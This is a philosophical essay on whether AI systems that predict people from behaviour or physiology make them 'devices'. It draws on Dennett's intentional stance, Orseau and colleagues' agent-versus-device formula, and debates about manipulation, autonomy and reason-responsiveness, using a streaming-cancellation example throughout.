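# When AI can predict people as mechanisms: manipulation, autonomy and the use of human biases

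## Predicting a person with and without goals and reasons

Predicting a person mechanistically means forecasting what they will do from regularities in their body, brain or past behaviour, without considering what they want or have reason to do. People rarely predict one another this way. Someone might expect a colleague to leave early on Friday because she wants to catch a train, without knowing anything about her nerve cells. Engineers do predict motors mechanistically, and an AI system trained on enough records of human behaviour might come to predict people in much the same way. It is disputed whether people would then count as mechanisms for that system, and whether it would be permissible for the system to treat them as such.

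Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do and called them stances. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the physical stance as predicting from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook uses a simple version of this stance to foresee what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

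The intentional stance takes more steps. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term here that covers beliefs, hopes and fears as well as intentions.) *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes.

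All three stances can apply to one object. A chess computer's opponent does best to take the intentional stance and ask what the most rational move would be. A programmer who wants to improve the machine takes the design stance and reads its program, while a repairman takes the physical stance and looks for the flooded circuit. The physical stance could in principle predict the computer's moves, but there are far too many variables for anyone to track. The design stance fails once an object stops working as designed, so it cannot predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do. The intentional stance is powerful and takes little effort, but it assumes rationality, so it cannot by itself predict a lapse. In practice, people supplement it with remarks such as that an opponent always forgets about the knight once the queen has moved. Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*,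 points out that such remarks rest on loose generalisations about human frailty, and that making them rigorous would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance. On this account, studying human error systematically already means moving away from the intentional stance.

### Agents, devices and three kinds of mechanistic model

The AI researchers Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) gave two of these stances a mathematical form in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it is trying to achieve, given what it believes about its surroundings. Every physical system can be described both ways. A thermostat can be described as following the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" or as trying to keep the room near the setting, and neither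 description is much simpler than the other. For a neural network that plays the board game go, the agent description, that it is trying to win, is much simpler than the device description, which is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Orseau and colleagues use a system's behaviour to calculate how probable it is that the system is an agent, which matters for the first of the views below.

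A mechanistic model of a person uses a device description to predict the person's choices without representing their goals or reasons. Such models occupy at least three levels that have little in common, though philosophers often treat them as a single level "below" that of goals and reasons.

The lowest level of prediction uses physics. The French mathematician Laplace imagined predicting the entire future of the universe from the laws of nature, a strategy Dennett calls grand and impractical. Whole human beings are predicted this way only in thought experiments, such as one Dennett borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians foresee the stock market by tracking particles.

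In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) imagined playing catch with a small boy who misses the ball and runs after it. Any observer would say that the boy is running to get the ball. But if a neurological technician could predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the changing states of his nervous system, without regard to where the ball is, the technician's model would not represent the ball as the boy's goal. Nobody could do anything close to this when Malcolm wrote. A few years later, Dennett remarked that hardly anyone knows enough about an individual's physiology to predict behaviour from it, outside a few areas such as the surgical care of epilepsy.

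The last kind of model uses only patterns in what people have done before, without physics or neurology. Dennett describes an asylum attendant managing a patient who does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant goes by how the patient has responded in the past, having given up on working out what it would be reasonable for the patient to do. A dog may do the same with its owner. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett reports a letter from a man whose dog whimpered for the chair he was sitting in, then went to scratch at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. Dennett offers a modest reading, on which the dog has simply learned that scratching is a stimulus that brings her master to the door. The more ambitious reading, that she tricked him, would require her to have some idea of what he believes.

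Evidence about one kind of model does not carry over to another. Success at forecasting people from records of their past behaviour is no reason to think that they are predictable from their neurons. Likewise, a conclusion that a philosopher draws by imagining a perfect physicist may not hold for a model trained on ten million purchases. The physicist could calculate what people would do in situations that no one has ever been in, but the model's success depends on future customers behaving roughly like past ones.

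### One subscription, two predictions

A woman is deciding late one evening whether to cancel a streaming subscription. A goal model predicts what she will do from what she wants and believes. She wants to spend less, and she believes that she has hardly watched anything since the spring and that the next payment falls on Friday, so the model predicts that she will cancel before then. A click model uses the hour, the position of the cancel button and her past clicks to estimate the probability that she will close the page without cancelling. It does not represent her wants or beliefs. It might give a high probability if most customers who arrive after eleven at night, and who have already left the page twice, leave it again.

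The two models may well make the same prediction about her, but they suggest different ways to keep her as a customer. The goal model points to things that bear on her decision, such as a lower price or a new series she would enjoy. The click model points to the button, which a manager could move to the bottom of a second page. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberate efforts to make an action harder than necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A manager could instead use the click model's forecasts to find where people get stuck and put the button there.

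A prediction can leave out any mention of a person's goals and still depend on them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to predict behaviour purely from physical stimuli and bodily responses. In reply, Dennett imagined a mathematician strapped into a box so that he can move only his head. The mathematician is shown a card asking what seven times five is, with one button under the number 35 and another under 34, and is given a few shocks to the feet. At the signal, he will press 35 with his forehead. This prediction can be stated entirely in terms of marks and motions, but it comes true because he knows the answer, wants the shocks to stop, and has only one movement available to act on that.

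A cancellation page is a little like this box. It offers only a few buttons, so the people who want to leave are nearly the same people who click in a certain spot. If the click model had learned only where on the screen people click, its predictions would go wrong as soon as the company redesigned the page, but the woman would look for the button if she wanted to leave. A model that doesn't mention goals may therefore succeed partly because of the goals of the people it predicts.

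### Predicting, classifying and treating

Suppose the click model predicts what she does better than any account of her wants. Three claims that are easily confused would still need separate arguments: that the model predicts her mechanistically, that she is a device for the model or for whoever runs it, and that the company may treat her as a device, arranging the page and the timing to keep her there.

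An example in Dennett's 1973 essay shows how predicting differs from classifying. Someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 for 18 times 6. Ordinarily one works out the answer and says yes. But the owner explains that his wife designed the machine and that she is no mathematician, so one has to go through her blueprints instead. The prediction no longer assumes that the machine calculates correctly, but nobody has shown that it doesn't, and it may well print 108. Similarly, a forecaster can predict the woman from the hour and the button without assuming that she acts for reasons, but this does not show that she has none.

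Malcolm thought the gap between predicting and classifying was smaller. He argued that a complete neurophysiological explanation of someone's movements would rule out explaining them by intentions, so anyone who accepted it would have to stop crediting people with purposes. Predicting would then lead directly to classifying. But he admitted at the end of the paper that he had not really proved the two explanations incompatible. His argument also requires a comprehensive theory of the nervous system, which a company with a good click model does not have.

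The step from classifying someone as a mechanism to treating them as one is harder to assess. Dennett holds that regarding something as an agent is logically distinct from giving it moral standing. A player who predicts a chess computer's moves from its goals does nothing monstrous by taking it apart afterwards, and a hunter can stalk a tiger by asking what he would do in its place. These cases show that being regarded as an agent is not sufficient for moral standing, but Dennett thinks it is necessary, because he regards the intentional stance as a precondition of any moral stance. Without it, he says, we might still care for people, but only as a gardener cares for flowers. The threat to people's moral standing therefore depends largely on whether mechanistic prediction obliges anyone to stop describing people as agents, or only makes that description unnecessary for some purposes.

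How someone treats a person can also be independent of whether or how they make predictions about that person. A surgeon may predict a seizure from the state of a patient's brain and still ask for consent before operating, and a company with no predictive model can make the cancel button hard to find for everybody. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made the difference between reasoning with a person and managing one central to this subject. That difference lies in how the person is treated, whatever the method of prediction.

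### Terms for judging the treatment

Autonomy is governing one's choices by values and reasons that one accepts as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that these must not be the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces", so the definition depends partly on the idea of manipulation, which is no clearer. Manipulation is influence, usually thought wrongful, that is neither force nor honest persuasion; guilt trips and nagging are everyday examples. Philosophers dispute its definition, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter that reviews the main attempts, ends with the suspicion that no definition will capture it.

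A person has a predictable bias when they depart from what their own aims and evidence support, regularly enough for someone else to forecast it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, although the two statements are equivalent.

Reason-responsiveness is a person's capacity to change a choice when the reasons for it change. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Dennett quotes, proposed a similar test, in which behaviour is rational if one can influence it by bringing up a logically relevant consideration. Suppose the woman closes the page without cancelling, as the click model predicted, but would have cancelled if she had learned that the service had dropped the one series she follows. She is responsive to that reason, even if the time of day usually predicts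 her behaviour well. MacIntyre believed that behaviour which passes the test cannot have sufficient causes that operate independently of deliberation. Dennett replies that hearing an argument is also a cause, since it moves the eardrum and has effects deep in the brain. A choice that was caused may therefore still be one that an argument could have changed.

### Four views

There are four competing views. Some apply Orseau and colleagues' definition, which makes agency relative to an observer, and conclude that people would be devices for any system that predicts them better when it doesn't attribute goals to them. Others hold that such a system, however accurate, would miss real patterns in human life that can only be described in terms of beliefs and desires. A third group thinks that, whether or not the classification is right, how the system may treat people depends on moral considerations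 and not on how it predicts them. A fourth group accepts that people are predictable in this way and would allow others to use this to steer them, as long as it is for their own good.

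## The view that people become devices for a strong enough predictor

A visitor watching a robot vacuum cleaner might say it is heading for the door because it wants to clean the hall. The engineer who programmed it knows that it turns left after every third bump, and can predict where it will be in five minutes without referring to any wants. On the first of the four views, the vacuum cleaner is an agent for the visitor and a device for the engineer, and there is no answer to which it really is. On this view, the same is true of people.

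On this view, an observer can describe anything that takes inputs and produces outputs as either an agent or a device, and the only basis for choosing is which description works better. That depends on the observer's data, models and computing power. People describe one another as agents because they cannot track one another's nerve cells or ten million past purchases. An AI system that could do so might predict people better without attributing goals to them, and people would then be devices for that system.

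### Scoring a path

Orseau and colleagues turned "works better" into a calculation for an artificial observer. The observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then asks how probable those outputs were under each kind of description. For devices, it considers many rules d that link inputs to outputs, gives each rule a prior weight w_d, and adds up the weighted probabilities:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, rule d)

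Statisticians call a weighted sum like this a mixture. The weights add up to one, so an observer who allows for more rules must give each rule less weight on average.

The agent mixture, M_g, has goals in place of rules. For each goal, the observer works out the best action at every step and assumes that an agent with that goal usually takes it but sometimes slips. Since the observer doesn't know how careless the agent is, it averages over all possible error rates. It then gives "agent" and "device" equal prior probabilities of one half, and Bayes' rule yields:

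P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter moves a yellow triangle one cell at a time. Each device rule determines the next move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead. That makes 24 possible situations and 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion. The agent descriptions involve only four goals, one for each balloon, but they have the advantage of a map, which the observer uses to calculate the best route to each balloon from every cell.

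The observer scores each mixture by its negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture gave to the whole path, with the sign reversed. Lower scores are better, and each point lower means the mixture gave the path about 2.7 times as much probability.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
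| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 6.85. Raising e to that power gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent description, so P(agent) is about 0.999. The triangle that wanders to the blue balloon takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs, but it also counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules.

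The random path shows that a high probability doesn't mean the observer has a good description. The formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have scored about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Both mixtures describe this path badly, one slightly less so than the other, and the formula doesn't allow for a third possibility.

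### How the observer's models change the verdict

On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.5. An observer who assumes that an agent keeps the same goal gets an agent score of 92.1, because the path is a very poor way of reaching any single balloon. This observer therefore concludes that the triangle is a device, with odds of about a trillion to one.

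Orseau and colleagues then let the observer consider agents that switch goals. Such an agent has a 1/(t + 1) chance of switching at step t, so switching becomes less likely over time. The agent score falls to 30.3, and the odds that the triangle is an agent become about 700 trillion to one. The triangle made the same moves in both cases, and only the observer's ideas about goals were different.

An invented example shows the reverse. Suppose a stronger observer finds a short rule that predicts the moves from the triangle's position and step count, lowering the device score from 64.5 to 25. The agent score is still 30.3. The 5.3-point difference now favours the device description by about 200 to 1, and P(agent) drops to about 0.005.

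The rule has to be short. An observer could predict any path perfectly by listing its moves, but there are 4⁵⁰ possible lists of 50 moves, and weighting them equally gives a score of 69.3. To do better, the stronger observer has to find some regularity in how the triangle moves.

The two examples make a good case that the verdict depends on the observer, but they don't show that it moves towards "device" as observers get stronger. In the published example, the better-equipped observer changed the verdict from device to agent. Only in the invented example does it change from agent to device.

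A stronger observer may have better models of goals as well as mechanisms. If the woman deciding whether to cancel her streaming subscription opens the cancellation page and then watches an episode, she looks erratic to an observer who assumes she only wants to save money. An observer who allows for her changing her mind can make sense of both actions.

### What computing power adds

The role of computing power depends on how the observer weights the device rules. One option is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every rule a computer program could express. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight doesn't depend on how long the program runs, so this prior suits an observer with unlimited computing power.

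One of these programs takes a goal, works out the best action and outputs it. Orseau and colleagues call it an interpreter for agents. The observer can use it to describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed length to the description. If the interpreter were, say, 100 bits long, the device score would be at most about 69 points worse than the agent score, however long the observer watched. But although this program counts as a device, it contains a goal and plans towards it, so an observer who used it to predict the woman would still be representing what she is trying to achieve.

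The speed prior also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, which puts this route at a much greater disadvantage. This creates the opposite problem, because agent descriptions aren't penalized for the time their planning takes, so almost everything might be classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by squaring the weight of each goal, so that the weight of a 10-bit goal drops from 1/1,024 to about one in a million. In a close case, that choice could determine whether someone counts as an agent.

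A claim about "strong enough" predictors needs a prior that reflects what a particular observer can compute and already knows. Orseau and colleagues suggest such a prior in a single sentence but do not develop it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop a similar idea for patterns in general, without discussing agency. Their observer looks for the program P that minimises

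length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(data))

but may use only programs that finish within a time limit. The first term is the length of the description, and the second is how much the data still surprise the observer. With a longer time limit, a different program may come out best.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on a row of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. Repeating the rule produces small patterns, called gliders, that travel along the row and collide. The researchers trained some neural networks to predict a later state of the row directly and others to work through the states in between. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, probably by learning how gliders move and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly had the shorter total description, probably because they had learned to apply the rule over and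 over.

A supporter of the first view could compare goals to gliders, which are useful to a weak observer but unnecessary for a strong one. The comparison shows that a strong predictor could, in principle, do without goals. But Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon. For natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, and they think simulating the data from the laws of physics would probably take more computation than any physical observer could manage.

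A predictor also needs information, not just computing power. *Relative Abstracted Agency*, a forum post about an idea from the user Audere, measures a target's agency by dividing the value to an observer of one bit of information about the target's goals by the value of one bit about its physical state. The ratio is low for a rock, whose position is more useful to know than any goals it might have, and high for a superintelligent AI. An observer with infinite computing power could simulate everything, but *Relative Abstracted Agency* adds that any observer that fits inside the universe would probably need a significant fraction of the information in a complicated target to simulate it well. A company has nothing like that much information about its customers' brains. Its best option for predicting them without considering their goals is to use their past behaviour, and how much success trained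 models have had with this is an empirical question.

### Agency relative to a frame

A judgement about agency may depend on more than predictive power. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that an observer must make a choice before applying any of these conditions. For instance, if someone is holding a stick, the observer can draw the boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick.

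The choice matters most for goals, because an observer can attribute a goal to anything. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues call the full set of choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

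If they are right, agency is relative to a frame, but a strong predictor gets no special authority. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary and say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and a better speedometer on the train would not make the passenger any more at rest. Someone who thinks an AI system's classification of the woman should outweigh her sister's has to explain why the best predictor should choose the frame.

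Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so an observer cannot distinguish a search for cheese from random wandering. If two mice respond to each other, the observer has to model what each expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

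They add that when a model fails to measure something, the flaw may be in the model. This is a problem for the first view, since people nearly always act among others who have their own goals. A device description might predict people better only because the available goal models were too crude.

### What a low probability of agency means

In Orseau and colleagues' formula, the probabilities of "agent" and "device" add up to one, so one can rise only if the other falls. This suits a question like whether a coin is fair or weighted, since it cannot be both. But they also hold that every physical system can be described in both ways. A P(agent) of 0.005 therefore means that, given the observer's models and weights, the device description predicts the triangle's path more simply, not that there is a 99.5% chance that the triangle has no goal.

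In the invented example, the agent score stayed at 30.3 when the stronger observer arrived, the same as when the odds favoured "agent" by 700 trillion to one. The goal description predicted the path just as well as before, and lost only because the competing description improved. Dennett goes further and argues that an observer who ignored the goal description would miss a real pattern.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, also treat the two descriptions as different kinds of explanation of the same behaviour rather than competing hypotheses. They prove that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes that behaviour the only optimal choice. They do this by supposing that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently.

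McGregor and colleagues, referring to the 2018 paper, point out that this is a difficulty for any attempt to recognise agents by their behaviour. The observer in the gridworld avoids it by considering only four goals, none of which is "make exactly these moves". A general test would need a way to tell natural goals from contrived ones. McGregor and colleagues do not have one, but suspect it will involve bounded rationality, which concerns how agents with limited memory or computing power act.

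Under other tests of agency, a system can be described as both an agent and a mechanism. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them. A system that passes this test will still pass after someone builds a better mechanistic predictor of it.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how often a pattern of behaviour would arise from pursuing randomly chosen rewards with how often it would arise from choosing actions at random. If a system can be in ten states and has four possible actions in each, it can behave in about a million ways, so a pattern that is optimal for one in every thousand reward functions gets a ratio of about 1,000. A stronger predictor cannot lower this ratio, because the baseline is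 random choice for every observer. Xu and Rivera's evidence is preliminary, and their attempts to check the measure in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive. Still, on either of these tests, a better predictor would not turn people into devices. That would happen only under a definition that compares the agent description with the best device description the observer has.

Some researchers look for agency inside the system instead. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) describe how the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a drop in oxygen. They locate agency partly in the gap between what a system anticipates and what happens to it, which exists even without an observer. Their definition also includes a gap between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them, so agency still depends partly on observers.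 *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) likewise rejects tests based on behaviour alone, on the grounds that someone prevented from acting may still have their full capacity to act.

Even if the relative definition is right, it does not follow that anyone may treat people as devices. Orseau and colleagues draw no ethical conclusion from it. Suppose the streaming company argued that it may treat the woman as a device because she is one for its click model. She would still be an agent for her sister, and for the company's own staff when she called to complain. The company would have to explain why it should act on the click model's classification rather than theirs. Its argument would also imply that a rival with a worse model had to reason with her, even if both companies had hidden the same button on the same second page.

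## The view that a predictor without goals and reasons misses something real

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett with the case of Martians who foresee the stock market by tracking particles. The case seems at first to support the view that people are devices to a strong enough predictor, since people are to these Martians what thermostats are to clever engineers. If people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view, then having beliefs seems to depend on who is looking.

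Dennett rejects this conclusion. He says that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Martians who never took it could therefore predict everything and still miss something real.

### The stockbroker and the telephone call

Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have dialled with the other hand or worded the order differently, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Dennett argues that if the Martians did not see that all these variations amount to the same order, they would have missed a real pattern. He adds that at some points in social life, what people do next depends on whether they have a particular belief or desire,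 however much they differ in other ways.

He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She learns that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles from the house. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection, so the correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian. The Earthling can make it because a driver who wants to get home with some wine will brake when necessary and get back into the car after visiting the shop.

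Dennett admits a flaw in the story: the Martian is competing against the Earthling, so it already treats one human being as having beliefs and wanting to win. He suggests disguising the Earthling as a Martian. He also argues that anyone who observes, theorises and communicates must take the intentional stance towards themselves, so the Martians have the concept of belief even if they fail to apply it to people. This argument does not apply to every predictor. A click model, for example, does not model itself and need not have the concept of belief.

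In the contest, the Earthling needs far less information than the Martian but predicts no better. So whatever the Martian misses cannot be a fact about what will happen next.

### Patterns as shorter descriptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what a predictor without goals and reasons could miss. His example uses pictures of 900 black or white dots. A program prints five black bars and lets random noise change some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Building on this, Dennett says that a real pattern exists in some data if a description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

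Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so nine wrong dots add only about 90 bits to the description of the bars. In two of Dennett's pictures a quarter of the dots are wrong, and listing those 225 dots one at a time would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 bits needed to send the picture dot by dot. A better code would need only about 730 bits, so the bars still count as real in those pictures. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars no longer saves any bits.

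Unlike Orseau and colleagues' formula, Dennett's test compares each description with the raw data, so an agent description and a device description can both pass.

He applies the idea to a world in which physical prediction is perfect. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours out of eight comes on, a cell with two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. That rule is the whole physics of this world. The world has gliders, much like those in Finzi and colleagues' experiment, and in principle someone could build a computer out of them and program it to play chess. An observer could predict the computer's next move by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out a good move. The second method sometimes fails, since the program may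 play badly or stray debris may break the machine. But the computer is still playing chess, even if an observer can predict its moves by the first method.

Although Dennett thinks patterns exist independently of the observer, he allows that the choice of which pattern to use sometimes depends on the observer. Suppose Brown and Jones each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behavior well on the whole, but they disagree about some cases, even about whether she will take her own life. Each man treats his own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one account the true description of her beliefs, and that the choice between them may depend on what is practical for the observer.

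### Malcolm's ladder

A pattern could be real without explaining anything. Malcolm argued in 1968 that if the nervous system completely explained people's behavior, their reasons would explain none of it. Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprinted Malcolm's essay next to Dennett's answer.

Malcolm imagines a man climbing a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof, and supposes that the state of the man's nervous system is enough to cause every movement he makes. Malcolm infers that, given that state, the man would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat, so wanting it made no difference. The man is like someone who turns a doorknob to open a door but doesn't open it, because a hidden electric mechanism does so at the same moment.

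The inference assumes that the man's nerves would have been the same without his desire. If the desire depends on the state of his nerves, then without it his nerves would have been different, and he might have stayed on the ground. Malcolm considered one version of this reply, that the desire is identical to a brain state, and objected that it makes no sense to look for an intention at some location in the brain. But the reply requires only the weaker claim that the man could not have lacked the desire while everything in his brain stayed the same, which doesn't give the desire a location.

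Malcolm also argued that nobody can consistently assert that people are mechanisms in his sense, because assertion is an intentional act. He accepted that this does not prove the theory false. Dennett agrees that people cannot give up the intentional stance altogether, since they would have to stop regarding even themselves as having beliefs, but he denies that this rules out a mechanistic theory of human beings.

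In Dennett's view, philosophers have misled themselves by choosing examples with very short mechanistic explanations. In one, a psychoanalyst suspects that a man cannot say the word "father" because of unconscious hatred, until a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain. In another, the wasp *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again. One experimenter got the same result forty times. It is wrong to credit the wasp with good reasons because she keeps checking when there is no longer any point, and she would be just as rigid if nobody knew the cause. A mechanistic explanation of an ordinary person's behaviour might take twenty volumes, and Dennett sees no reason to think it would show the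 behaviour to be unreasonable.

For Dennett, what matters is whether an input has its effect as information or by "short-circuit". Someone who creeps up behind a man and yells "flinch, please!" will make him flinch, but the man isn't complying with a request. Dennett also imagines a surgeon who implants in Tom, an only child, the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When someone asks for the brother's name, Tom is baffled, thinks back over his childhood and gives up the belief. If he clung to it against all the evidence, Dennett would say that the surgery had damaged his rationality.

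### Changing the reason and changing the nerves

Philosophers of causation have since developed another answer to Malcolm. In *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, Woodward (2008) explains causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second in any other way, would change the second.

Suppose a neighbour tells the man on the ladder that his hat has blown down on the other side of the house, and he climbs down. He would also have climbed down if the neighbour had shouted, sent a text message or held up the hat, although each would have affected different nerves. If instead his neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern that still amounted to wanting the hat and believing it was on the roof, he would have kept climbing. Philosophers call a causal relation like this realisation-insensitive, because the effect does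 not depend on which physical state realises the cause. Some of them conclude that his reason, rather than the exact state of his neurons, caused him to climb, which is the opposite of Malcolm's conclusion.

Dennett gives a similar example in a footnote to *Real Patterns*, in which a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by will understand it, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. He takes this to show that predictive patterns of this kind have causal power.

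The most disputed part is the claim that the neurons are not the cause. It relies on proportionality, the idea that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. McDonnell (2016) argues that proportionality should not be used to rescue the causal power of the mind. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's approach picks out explanations at the wrong level, including some so general that they are almost empty. An extreme example would be that the man climbed because something happened that was enough to make him climb. Even supporters of the approach disagree about proportionality. *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, a chapter that defends Woodward's views, disagrees with the philosopher Peter Menzies about its role.

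These disputes are about whether the reason, the neurons or both should be called the cause. We don't have to settle them to know that news about the hat will bring the man down.

### Stich's objections

Stich (2011) criticises Dennett's instrumentalism in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay written before *Real Patterns* appeared. On Dennett's view, beliefs and desires are tools for prediction, and using them implies nothing about what goes on in the head. Dennett had admitted that if some "people" turned out to be puppets remotely controlled by Martians, it would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. Stich asks why it should, since the puppets would be just as predictable from their apparent beliefs and desires as anyone else, and Dennett's definition requires nothing more. Stich concludes that the ordinary concept of belief concerns internal states that help to cause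 behaviour, and that science could therefore discover that people have no beliefs.

The puppets do show that a pattern in outward behaviour is not enough to make something responsive to reasons. A puppet on a ladder might come down when told about the hat, but only because its operator had heard the news and thought about it. A person is responsive to reasons only if the news works through that person's own perception and thinking. This is a modest claim about what goes on inside people, since it doesn't require the brain to store each belief as a separate item.

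Stich's other main objection is that Dennett's theory describes ideally rational beings. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums. If the boy were ideally rational, that explanation would be ruled out, and we would have to conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Psychologists' research on errors in reasoning would also make no sense. Stich prefers Dennett's looser version, in which people use experience to correct the ideal, but he would drop the ideal altogether because he thinks we judge others by their similarity to ourselves.

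Responding to reasons does not require ideal rationality either. If the boy recounts the coins when a customer points out the mistake, he is responding to a reason, even if he makes the same mistake with every customer.

### Whether the Martians could work out the groupings

A Martian that can predict everything could presumably also calculate which movements would result in an order for 500 shares. It would then know that those movements were interchangeable, and it is not obvious what it would still be missing. The stockbroker example does not settle this, because someone can know that spark plugs are interchangeable without attributing beliefs to an engine.

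Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter standard, which he calls the unity condition. If an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the stimulus explains the movement and there is no need to mention what the animal wants. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in situations that share only the fact that it can do something to get food. Bennett thinks that talk of wants and beliefs is justified only when it unites episodes like these, which would otherwise have nothing in common. The condition excludes thermostats, to which Dennett is willing to attribute beliefs of a sort.

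The woman with the streaming subscription could press the cancel button, phone the company or ask her bank to block the payment. These actions have little in common physically, but each would stop the money leaving her account, and she would lose interest in all of them if she learned that the service had become free. A Martian that grouped her actions this way, and used the grouping to work out what news would change them, would in effect be attributing a goal to her and taking the intentional stance. If it calculated each case separately instead, it would predict her just as accurately but would not know what connected her actions.

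### A fact about the person

If someone told the woman that the service had dropped her series, then her sister, the company and the Martians would all see whether she cancelled. The click model may be unable to represent the news, but that limitation of the model doesn't make her any less responsive to the news. She would also be just as responsive if the formula in *Agents and Devices* classified her as a device.

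Almost every conversation about what to do provides evidence that people respond to reasons in this sense. But they do so to varying degrees. The woman might respond to a price rise but ignore a warning about her spending, or she might weigh both in the morning and neither at midnight. A general argument about human beings cannot establish how responsive she is to a particular reason on a particular night.

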